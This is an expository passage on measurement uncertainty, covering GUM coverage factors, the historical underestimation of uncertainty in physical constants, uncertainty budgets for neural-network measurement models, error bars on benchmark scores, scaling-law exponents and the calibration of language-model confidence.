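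Customers and regulators often want an interval instead of a standard deviation. To get one, the laboratory multiplies the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3, and calls the result the expanded uncertainty. For 99 percent confidence, a normal distribution would require a factor of 2.58. JCGM uses 2.92 here because some components are only roughly known. For instance, the laboratory trusts its limits on the temperature difference only to within 50 percent. Multiplying the 32 nanometres by 2.92 gives an expanded uncertainty of 93 nanometres.

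The largest entry in this budget came from another laboratory, which had calibrated the standard against a better one. Metrologists call a result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of such calibrations connects it to a reference and each calibration has a stated uncertainty.

### What the 99 percent assumes

The 99 percent depends on assumptions, and nobody has observed it as a frequency. The first assumption is that the measurand is defined well enough to have practically one value. JCGM also assumes that the laboratory has corrected its result for all recognised significant systematic effects and made every effort to find such effects. A metrologist who suspects an offset but can't measure it can describe it with a probability distribution and include it in the budget. The budget omits unsuspected offsets, such as heat in the clutch example, and blunders, such as a wrongly copied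 reading.

A level of confidence is known only to the extent that the assumptions about the distributions are justified, and JCGM considers it impractical to distinguish between levels that differ by one or two percentage points. The difference between 99 and 98 percent is therefore not meaningful in most budgets, although the expected number of failures is twice as high at 98 percent.

### The record of published uncertainties

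Physical constants offer an unusual chance to check old uncertainty statements, because later measurements are often accurate enough to show how large the earlier errors were. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, found that the uncertainties reported for historical measurements and recommended values were consistently too small. They compared this with psychological experiments in which people give ranges that are too narrow for quantities they don't know.

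The speed of light is a well-known example. According to *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019), in 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge began the practice of adjusting the physical constants, which involves collecting the best measurements available at a given time. In 1941 Birge recommended a speed of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. The value now fixed by definition is 299,792.458, so the error was about four times the stated uncertainty. Particle physicists responded to similar experiences by raising their standard of proof, and they generally announce a discovery only if the result is at least five standard deviations from what existing theory predicts. If the distribution were normal and the standard deviation correct, chance would produce so large a deviation less than once in a million tries, so the threshold leaves a wide margin for errors in both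 assumptions.

The GUM came later, so these constants don't test it directly, but it still depends on the kind of judgement that failed in 1941. Someone has to recognise the systematic effects and choose the Type B distributions, and the law of propagation can't correct a poor choice.

Metrologists can reply that comparisons between laboratories expose such failures. Suppose two laboratories measure the same end gauge using separate standards, and each states an uncertainty of 32 nanometres. The difference between their results should then have a standard deviation of about 45 nanometres. If the results differ by 200 nanometres, at least one budget is probably missing something. If both laboratories had padded their uncertainties to 100 nanometres, the same difference would have looked ordinary and nobody would have investigated. Grégis asks whether uncertainties should favour safety or precision,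 and proposes that science achieves accuracy gradually by correcting errors. On that view, a narrow uncertainty can be useful even when it proves wrong, because the conflicting results lead someone to look for the cause.

This is a good reply, but comparing results protects the scientific record better than it protects someone who uses a single result. Anyone who relied on the 1941 speed of light had already used the wrong interval when the value was corrected. Comparison also reveals only the errors that laboratories do not share. If both laboratories had used the same standard for the end gauge, any error in the standard would have cancelled out of the difference.

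### A neural network as the measurement model

Some measurands have no practical formula, and metrologists increasingly use neural networks for them. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on this at the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL). It treats a trained network as the measurement model f. The GUM's usual calculation assumes that f is known, typically from physics, so only the inputs are uncertain. A network's f is learned from data, so it is uncertain too.

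Adel and colleagues set seven requirements for evaluating that uncertainty. The network must be flexible enough to fit the real relationship and must work on new data. The evaluation should account for random effects, gaps in the training data, and uncertainty in the inputs. The method should also follow metrology's definitions and remain practical for large networks. The first two requirements come before the rest because a network's output doesn't show which patterns it has missed. The last two often conflict, since methods that need less computation tend to depart from the definitions.

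In *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models*, Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues (2025) propose giving the network its own line in the uncertainty budget. They consider deterministic networks that output a number. After training, they calibrate the network as if it were an instrument. For each of many reference values of the measurand, they collect 30 corresponding sets of inputs and run them through the network. The difference between the mean prediction and the reference value gives a correction, and the scatter of the predictions gives what they call the measurement model uncertainty. If this is negligible compared with the uncertainty from the inputs, the ordinary GUM calculation applies. Otherwise, they improve the training data and try again.

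They first tried this on a circuit for measuring resistance, for which a formula exists. They wanted an uncertainty of at most 1 percent for resistances from 100 to 5,000 ohms. A network trained on 5,000 simulated examples had a root-mean-square error of about 84 ohms, and its model uncertainty came close to the 1 percent limit at many resistances. A second network, trained on 490,000 examples, had an error of about 17 ohms, and its model uncertainty met the target. On a real resistor of nominally 1,100 ohms, only the second network's result was compatible with the formula's.

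In Angrisani and colleagues' other case, which has no convenient formula, the network estimates the electrical output of a gas and steam power plant from air temperature, air pressure, humidity and condenser vacuum. They put the model uncertainty at 0.14 percent and the contribution of the inputs at 0.77 percent, and concluded that they could neglect the model uncertainty.

That is not always possible, so Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues extended the method in *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements* (2026). A program draws random values for the inputs according to their uncertainties and runs each set through the network. It then replaces each output with many random draws from the distribution found in calibration. Together, these draws form a distribution for the measurand that reflects both kinds of uncertainty. For the power plant, with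 a different set of assumed sensors, the inputs contributed 1.5 megawatts of uncertainty and the model 0.6. The combined uncertainty was 1.7 megawatts around an estimate of 451.0, with a 95 percent interval from 448.0 to 454.1. In a second case, a network estimated the charge left in a battery from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. The inputs contributed 1.4 percentage points and the model 0.3, and the combined uncertainty was 1.5.

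The nested method closely matches the root of the sum of squares, which Angrisani and colleagues use as a benchmark. This is good evidence that the combining step works, but it doesn't show that the 0.6 megawatts is correct. The same network's root-mean-square error was 4.7 megawatts. If errors in use were that large and normally distributed, an interval of about 3 megawatts either side of the estimate would contain only about half of them, not 95 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the data included artificial noise of 5 percent on every input, which may exceed the noise of the sensors in use.

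The gap more likely comes from the definition of model uncertainty, which Angrisani and colleagues give in the 2025 paper as the dispersion of the mean prediction. Averaging 30 predictions reduces their scatter by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. If the later figure follows the same definition, single predictions scatter by about 3.3 megawatts. Some of that scatter comes from noise in the inputs, so adding all of it to the 1.5 megawatts would count the noise twice. Still, a plant operator receives one prediction, not the mean of 30. Counting how often the 95 percent intervals contain the plant's recorded output would show whether the stated uncertainty is right.

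### The component that resists evaluation

Even a careful calibration leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing the class of functions the network can learn from. Someone makes this choice before training, mainly by choosing the architecture, and the best function in the class may still differ from the true relationship. Angrisani and colleagues assume that it does not and set this component to zero. They note that practitioners generally neglect it because estimating it would require them to express doubt about which class is right, and that practitioners consider such an analysis unfeasible.

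Particle physicists have run into the same problem. Badger and Bullock (2020), in *Using neural networks for efficient evaluation of high multiplicity scattering amplitudes*, trained networks to approximate quantities physicists need to predict particle collisions. To estimate the uncertainty, they retrained the networks from different random starting weights on the same data, then from the same starting weights on resampled data. They combined the two spreads by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They left out the effect of the architecture because it was hard to calculate and the other errors were large. The omission was less risky in their case because they could check the networks against a slower program that computes the same quantities to high precision.

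Retraining measures how much networks differ, so it misses errors they share. If the architecture makes them all wrong in the same direction, the spread will be small, as it is between two laboratories that share a faulty standard. The GUM would let a metrologist enter a Type B estimate for the architecture, but no handbook gives limits for it. Trying other architectures helps, although nobody knows whether those tried are a fair sample of the alternatives. Similar accuracy on test data doesn't resolve this either. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) presents real-world evidence that models that predict equally well can differ systematically in the quantity they measure, particularly when they are used on data that differ from the test data.

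A physical reference can make the problem smaller. Thermocouples drift at high temperatures, so NPL's self-validating thermocouple, described by Adel and colleagues, contains a piece of metal with a known melting point. The reading when the metal melts shows how far the thermocouple has drifted. A learned model with only a few interpretable parameters finds when melting begins and gives an uncertainty for it, and the device then recalibrates itself against the known temperature. The learned part is narrow enough to check, and the reference value comes from physics. Metrology institutes are also preparing guidance for messier applications. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) covers networks that interpret optical pulse signals, which track changes in blood volume.

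### Answers without a measurand

All of these networks estimate a physical quantity, but a language model often receives questions that don't specify one. "What is the population of London?" leaves out the boundary and the date, so it has the same problem as the thickness of an uneven sheet. "Should I refinance my mortgage?" asks for advice, which has no range of possible values and so can't have uncertainty in the GUM's sense. The share of correct answers on a fixed test can serve as a measurand, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has proposed statistical models for such scores. However, a score describes the whole test rather than a particular answer.

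When a language model is asked for the boiling point of ethanol at a stated pressure, there is a measurand, but most of the uncertainty budget is missing. The input is a question, which has no standard uncertainty, and its wording has no unit in which to express a sensitivity coefficient. Asking the question ten times and calculating the scatter, as in a Type A evaluation, would not reveal an error shared by all ten answers, just as ten weighings would not reveal that a scale reads 200 grams heavy. Adel and colleagues want to trace a network's inputs back to a measuring device, which is feasible for a thermocouple. Most of the text that language models learn from lacks this traceability, so even a correct boiling point comes without an uncertainty that a laboratory could enter in its own budget.

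## Sampling error in Monte Carlo and in model testing

A user who can't get an uncertainty for one answer can still estimate how often a model is wrong by checking a sample of its answers. That estimate has sampling error, which is familiar to scientists from Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an average from cases drawn at random.

### The error bar of a Monte Carlo average

An engineer could apply the method to Chase's clutch. A program draws a random hub width, roller radius and ring diameter, calculates the resulting angle, and repeats this for 10,000 imaginary clutches. The average of the 10,000 angles estimates the average over all the clutches the factory could make. If the draws are independent and single results have standard deviation σ, the average of n results has, like the mean of n laboratory readings, a standard deviation of

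standard error = σ/√n.

The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of n draws has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The clutch angle has a standard deviation of about 0.22 degrees, so 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.0022 degrees, and four times as many would halve it. The program can estimate σ from the same draws, so a single run gives both the average and its error bar. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, which makes the method attractive for problems with hundreds of them.

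A range of about two standard errors either side contains the true average 95 percent of the time, provided the sample is large enough for its average to follow a normal distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, doesn't need that approximation. If the draws are independent and all lie between a and b, then for any sample size

P(|sample average − true average| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²).

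For a failure rate, each draw is 0 or 1, so b − a = 1. With 1,000 draws, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate within 4.3 percentage points of the true rate with at least 95 percent probability. For a rate near 5 percent, the standard error gives a margin of only 1.4 points, because the draws vary less when the rate is low. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it allows for the largest possible variation.

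Both results assume that the program draws from the intended distribution. Suppose the vendor's rollers are all 0.0002 inches too large, but the program draws them around their nominal size. The average angle is then off by 0.12 degrees, more than 50 times the standard error. More draws would narrow the error bar without correcting this error.

### Asking the same model again

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its score, so the same question can get different answers. Repeating a question is therefore a Monte Carlo procedure, but the distribution it samples is the model's own. Suppose a model's answers for a boiling point average 75 °C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the correct value is 71. After 100 repetitions, the standard error is 0.2 degrees, and the 95 percent range of 74.6 to 75.4 misses the correct value by a wide margin. If the model's average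 answer is off by b, the mean square error of an average of n answers is

b² + σ²/n,

and repetition reduces only the second term. Taking a vote among the answers has the same weakness, since the most common answer can be wrong.

Scatter can still reveal some errors. If ten repetitions give ten different boiling points, at least nine are wrong.

Asking other models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, report that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all answered 27 when asked for a random number between 1 and 50. A fourth, xAI's Grok, gave 42 and then 27. This question has no correct answer, but treating the four models' answers to another question as independent would overstate the evidence.

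### A test score as a Monte Carlo estimate

Testing a model on a labelled sample is different, because someone compares each answer with the correct one and any bias shows up as errors. Each question is a draw that counts as 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The average of the draws is the error rate p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, 50 errors in 1,000 questions give a rate of 5 percent with a standard error of 0.7 points. As with the rollers, the error bar doesn't account for drawing from the wrong distribution. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a set of comments by academics, cites field reports of a gap between benchmark scores and results in real use.

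Even with suitable questions, a single score can stand for two different quantities. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included.

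Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. Suppose a model always answers 120 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly, gets each of another 60 right half the time, and always fails the last 20, so its expected score is 75 percent. The sampling error in measuring its benchmark accuracy comes only from the 60 questions it answers inconsistently, while the error in estimating its generalized accuracy also comes from the selection of the 200 questions.

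| Answers per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 points |

Repeating the same questions can make the error in benchmark accuracy as small as anyone likes, but reducing the error in generalized accuracy much below 2.4 points requires new questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. For the invented benchmark with one answer per question, this gives 3.1 points, which is a valid error bar for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

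Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer choosing a model for similar questions would then have little reason to prefer the one with the higher score.

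The publication also tries out generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In a simple version, the probability P that a model answers a question correctly satisfies

log(P/(1 − P)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question,

and the difficulties follow a common bell-shaped distribution. Fitting this to the results gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but an interval from a badly specified model could be too narrow.

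Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from question to question. To get a more precise score on the table task, an evaluator should therefore put more of the effort into new questions, while repeated answers are more useful on the logic task. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, so those labels are a poor guide to which questions a model will miss.

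Draws in a test aren't always independent. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may miss several of them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Miller, in a report for Anthropic, corrects the standard error for such clusters. The slides of *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* accept Miller's large-sample formulas as statistically correct but call them "very myopic" and recommend generalized linear models instead. One weakness of large-sample formulas is that √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero if a model answers all of 20 questions correctly.

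### When a test finds no failures

A model that fails on one question in ten has a 12 percent chance of passing 20 in a row. A model with failure rate p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5 percent when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A test of n trials without a failure therefore puts the failure rate below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, which is known as the rule of three. Supporting a limit of 1 percent takes 300 trials without a failure, and supporting 0.1 percent takes 3,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

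The 95 percent describes the procedure. If the true rate were above 3/n, a test would come out clean less than 5 percent of the time.

Testing becomes impractical for very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argued this for software in systems such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the rule of three, supporting the FAA's limit of one failure per billion flight hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000.

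Engineers reach such low rates in hardware by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent parts. Keeping two computers physically apart makes it plausible that their parts wear out independently. Butler and Finelli did not accept that independence is plausible for software mistakes, because separately written programs may fail on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), 27 programs written separately to one specification failed together more often than independence would predict. Measuring how often two programs fail together takes as long as testing the combined system if the joint rate is one in a billion.

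The argument applies at least as strongly to neural networks. Their errors come from training rather than wear, and similar training data is an obvious reason why networks might fail together. Developers also replace models often, and a test of the old version supports a limit for the new one only if someone can show that the change doesn't matter.

Many uses of neural networks don't need an error rate as low as one in a billion, and software can run tests much faster than an aircraft accumulates flight hours. Supporting a limit of one error in a million takes 3 million trials without an error, which is feasible if a computer can mark the answers. If people mark them at one a minute, marking takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

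Rare failures can be measured with fewer draws if the engineer knows which inputs tend to cause them. For the clutch, Chase's figures give a predicted failure rate of about six in a million, so a million ordinary draws would produce about six failures, give or take 2.4. With importance sampling, the program draws extreme dimensions more often than the factory would produce them, then gives those draws less weight to keep the average correct. To set the weights, the engineer has to know how likely each combination of dimensions is in production. This is possible for three machined dimensions, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a language model will be asked a given question.

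### Correcting a model with a small labelled sample

When correct labels are scarce, a model can supply cheap approximate ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a way of using them safely, which they call prediction-powered inference. Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its archived scans show a certain disease. A network reads 100,000 of them, and radiologists read another 500 from the same archive, picked at random. The network reads those 500 too. The method adds a correction to the network's average:

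estimate = average prediction on the 100,000 + average of (label − prediction) on the 500.

The network flags disease in 12 percent of the 100,000 scans. Among the 500, it flags 65, but 20 of those are healthy. It also misses 5 diseased scans, so the radiologists count 50. The average of label minus prediction is −15/500, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9 percent.

The error bar has a part for each average, and the two add as variances:

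SE² = variance of the predictions/N + variance of (label − prediction)/n.

With N = 100,000, the first part is negligible. The second gives a standard error of 1.0 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 11 percent. The radiologists' labels alone give 10 percent with a standard error of 1.3 points, and the hospital would need about 900 labels to match the combined method's precision. The network's predictions alone give 12 percent with a standard error of 0.1 points, but that standard error leaves out the network's bias.

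If the random sample of labels is large enough, the interval is valid however poor the network is, because the correction removes the bias whatever its cause. A poor network only widens the interval, sometimes beyond what the labels alone would give, and a later version of the method deals with this by giving unhelpful predictions less weight. The interval describes the archive as a whole, so a patient whose scan the network has flagged can't use it to bound the error of that reading.

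The same correction works when a second language model marks the answers in a test and people mark a small random sample of them. The rule of three still applies, so even if the people agree with the model on all 500 answers they check, the two could disagree on up to 0.6 percent of the rest.

### The price of a smaller error

All of these methods measure a model's error and leave it unchanged. Coveney and Succi argue that reducing the error of language models costs far too much for scientific use. They start from a relation that holds for many numerical methods,

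error = A/N^α,

where N is the amount of resources, A is a constant and α is the exponent. Cutting the error by a factor of k takes k^(1/α) times the resources.

| Method | Exponent α | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order grid method, one dimension | 2 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Monte Carlo | 1/2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Language models, optimistic figure | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

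Coveney and Succi note that scientists already find the Monte Carlo exponent hard to live with. They take the language-model exponents from a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, the most favourable of which is 0.1. For power consumption they use 0.05, at which a tenfold reduction in error requires 10²⁰ times as much power. They define a "wall" as a negative exponent, at which more resources make the result worse. The exponents have so far stayed positive, and they don't claim that progress has stopped.

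However, the quantity in the 2020 study is training loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that a model given the text "I really like" assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39. Two chemists can describe the same correct result in different words, so a model can get the chemistry right and still have a higher loss because it did not predict the wording. Raschka stresses that this metric does not measure success at solving tasks.

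Coveney and Succi concede much of this, calling loss "a rather slippery and ill-defined concept" and accepting that mispredicting the next word often has no consequences. But they maintain that the difference between loss and error would disappear if models had to do quantitative scientific work. That is doubtful, since even in a calculation the author can choose the words, notation and order of steps, and the loss also depends on how well the model predicts those choices.

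Critics raised a related point about the loss that remains with unlimited resources. If a text reports fair coin flips, the best possible prediction for each is one half, so the loss can't go below 0.69 per flip. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply to this objection. They call the remaining loss a pedestal and write the total as

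L = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀)/N^α,

where L₀ is the pedestal and L₁ is the loss at N = 1. The part above the pedestal may fall with an exponent of about 1/3, the figure they take from a later scaling study known as Chinchilla. But for large N, the pedestal makes up most of the total, so the total falls much more slowly, and they conclude that scaling remains unsustainable.

The calculation is correct but doesn't support the conclusion. Take L₁ = 1 and L₀ = 0.2. Raising N from a million to a billion lowers the total loss by only 3.5 percent, from 0.208 to 0.2008. Over the same range, the part of the loss that a better model could remove falls tenfold, from 0.008 to 0.0008. An exponent fitted to the total loss looks tiny here because the model is approaching the best possible prediction.

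Scaling takes a lot of computation even on this more favourable reading. With an exponent of 1/3, reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times the resources. If model size and training data must both grow by that factor, the computation, which is roughly proportional to their product, grows a million times. That is far less than ten billion times, but far more than the hundred times needed for Monte Carlo. Succi and colleagues also offer an explanation for why exponents should be small. In a theory by Sharma and Kaplan, the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. Any data with d above 40 then have an exponent below 0.1, and data with abrupt variations, like the velocities in a turbulent fluid, scale worse.

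Recent models with similar pretraining loss can differ considerably in performance. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this stage does not affect pretraining loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to later training. A forecast based on the loss exponent would not have predicted that progress.

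The loss itself has also fallen faster since early 2026. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

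This doesn't directly refute a small exponent, because Cotra and Denain plot loss against time, whereas the exponent relates loss to resources. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training computation. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. If so, some of the acceleration came from using more computing power. Mowshowitz adds that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though he doubts that the acceleration is a measurement artefact.

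Research matters to the argument because the ten billion figure is for a tenfold reduction by scale alone. Better methods can lower A or raise α, and a power law fitted to older models can't predict when that will happen. To find out how often the model gets tax questions wrong, an accountant needs a labelled sample of tax questions, because a lower loss on OpenAI's code doesn't measure that.

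## Calibrated confidence and selective prediction

An accountant who tests a model on a labelled sample of tax questions learns one error rate for all of them. Most models can also give a confidence score with each answer. If the scores are good, the accountant can use their sum to predict how many answers in a new batch are wrong, and sort by them to find the answers a person should check. The prediction works only if the scores match frequencies, so that answers scored 80% are right about 80% of the time. Sorting requires only that wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

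### What calibration means

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(the answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Nobody can check this exactly, because a labelled sample may contain only one answer with a confidence of, say, 0.8137. Evaluators therefore group answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

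ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose a model assigns 60 percent confidence to 100 answers and gets 80 right, and assigns 80 percent confidence to another 100 and gets 60 right. If all 200 share one wide bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70 percent, so the ECE is zero. With separate bins it is 0.2. Bins that are too narrow can inflate the ECE. If each bin holds a single answer, its accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so even perfectly calibrated forecasts of 80 percent show an average gap of 0.32. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the binned estimate is biased, and that the bias fades if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

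The choice of binning rule can have a moderate effect on expected calibration error (ECE) in practice. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports ECEs from 0.133 to 0.156 for one set of confidences under five binning rules. Two adjusted versions of the same confidences had lower ECEs under every rule, always in the same order. An ECE is therefore more useful for comparing methods under one rule than as a figure in an error budget.

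### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A forecaster who assigns 80 percent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. A second forecaster assigns 98 percent to 500 of the answers, of which 490 are right, and 62 percent to the other 500, of which 310 are right. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and separates the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones.

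The usual measure of that usefulness is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often someone would win a bet that the right answer has the higher score. The constant forecaster scores 0.5, the same as chance, because every pair is a tie.

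The Brier score covers both calibration and sorting. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If answers with a stated confidence of p are in fact right with probability q, their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero only when the forecaster states the true probability, so stating any other probability increases the expected loss. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and the logarithmic loss used in training is also proper. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is small when the forecaster can separate answers that are nearly always right from the rest. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), every strictly proper scoring rule splits this way into a calibration part and a discrimination part.

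| | Always 80% | 98% or 62% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.128 |

### Adding up the stated probabilities

If the confidences p₁, …, pₙ are calibrated on a batch of answers, the expected number of errors in it is

(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ).

Both forecasters correctly predict 200 errors in the 1,000 answers. The formula holds even if the errors are related, because expected values always add. Dependence does affect how far the actual number may be from the prediction. If the errors were independent, the total for the more informative forecaster would usually be within about 23 of the prediction, but one misread tax rule could make dozens of answers wrong at once.

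The calibration has to hold for the batch being forecast. If a client sends 500 questions that are all like the harder 500, there will be about 190 errors. The constant forecaster predicts 100, while the forecaster who assigned 62 percent confidence to those answers predicts 190.

Adding up a model's stated probabilities can badly underestimate its errors, as a test on unsolved mathematics shows. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of resolving, with a probability for each. They removed 13 that had already been solved or were badly posed. The probabilities for the other 87 added up to 53.67 expected successes, but the model resolved 9, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. An error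 budget based on those probabilities would have allowed for about 33 failures, when there were 78.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE is 0.513, and the Brier score is 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50 percent would have given. However, the AUROC is 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of at least 75 percent, or 24 percent, compared with 7 percent of the rest. A mathematician could have used the stated probabilities to decide where to start, though the AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. The design probably made the overconfidence look worse than it would on a random list of conjectures, because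 a model that picks problems by its own estimates tends to pick ones it has overestimated. Users who let a model choose its own tasks will face the same effect.

### Temperature scaling

Overconfidence is often easy to reduce when labelled data are available. Guo and colleagues studied image and document classifiers. They found that the average confidence of a five-layer network with a 1998 design was close to its accuracy, while a modern 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence.

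A classifier computes a score z for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, T, before the conversion:

probability of label k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T).

If the labels score 4, 2 and 1, the top label gets a probability of 84 percent at T = 1 and 63 percent at T = 2. The developer picks the T that minimises the logarithmic loss on a labelled sample. Changing T doesn't change which label ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same.

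On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, this reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, it reduced a 152-layer network's ECE from 5.5 to 1.9 percent. A more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted the labelled sample and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5 percent.

A single temperature corrects a network's overall level of confidence, but it can't fix a network that is overconfident about one kind of question and underconfident about another. When there are only two labels, it also leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* partly addresses these problems by fitting a separate temperature for each group of questions, which cut the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.073. All such corrections assume that the labelled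 sample resembles the questions the network is given in use.

### How well current language models do

Three common ways to get a confidence from a language model are to ask it for a percentage, to compute the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is right, and to draw several answers and count how many agree. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared these methods on 1,500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured calibration error with a root-mean-square variant of the ECE.

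| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 0.825 |

The model's stated confidence was nearly always close to 100 percent, even when it gave several incompatible answers to the same question. Its confidences in those answers should have added up to 100 percent, but they missed that total by about 500 percentage points on average.

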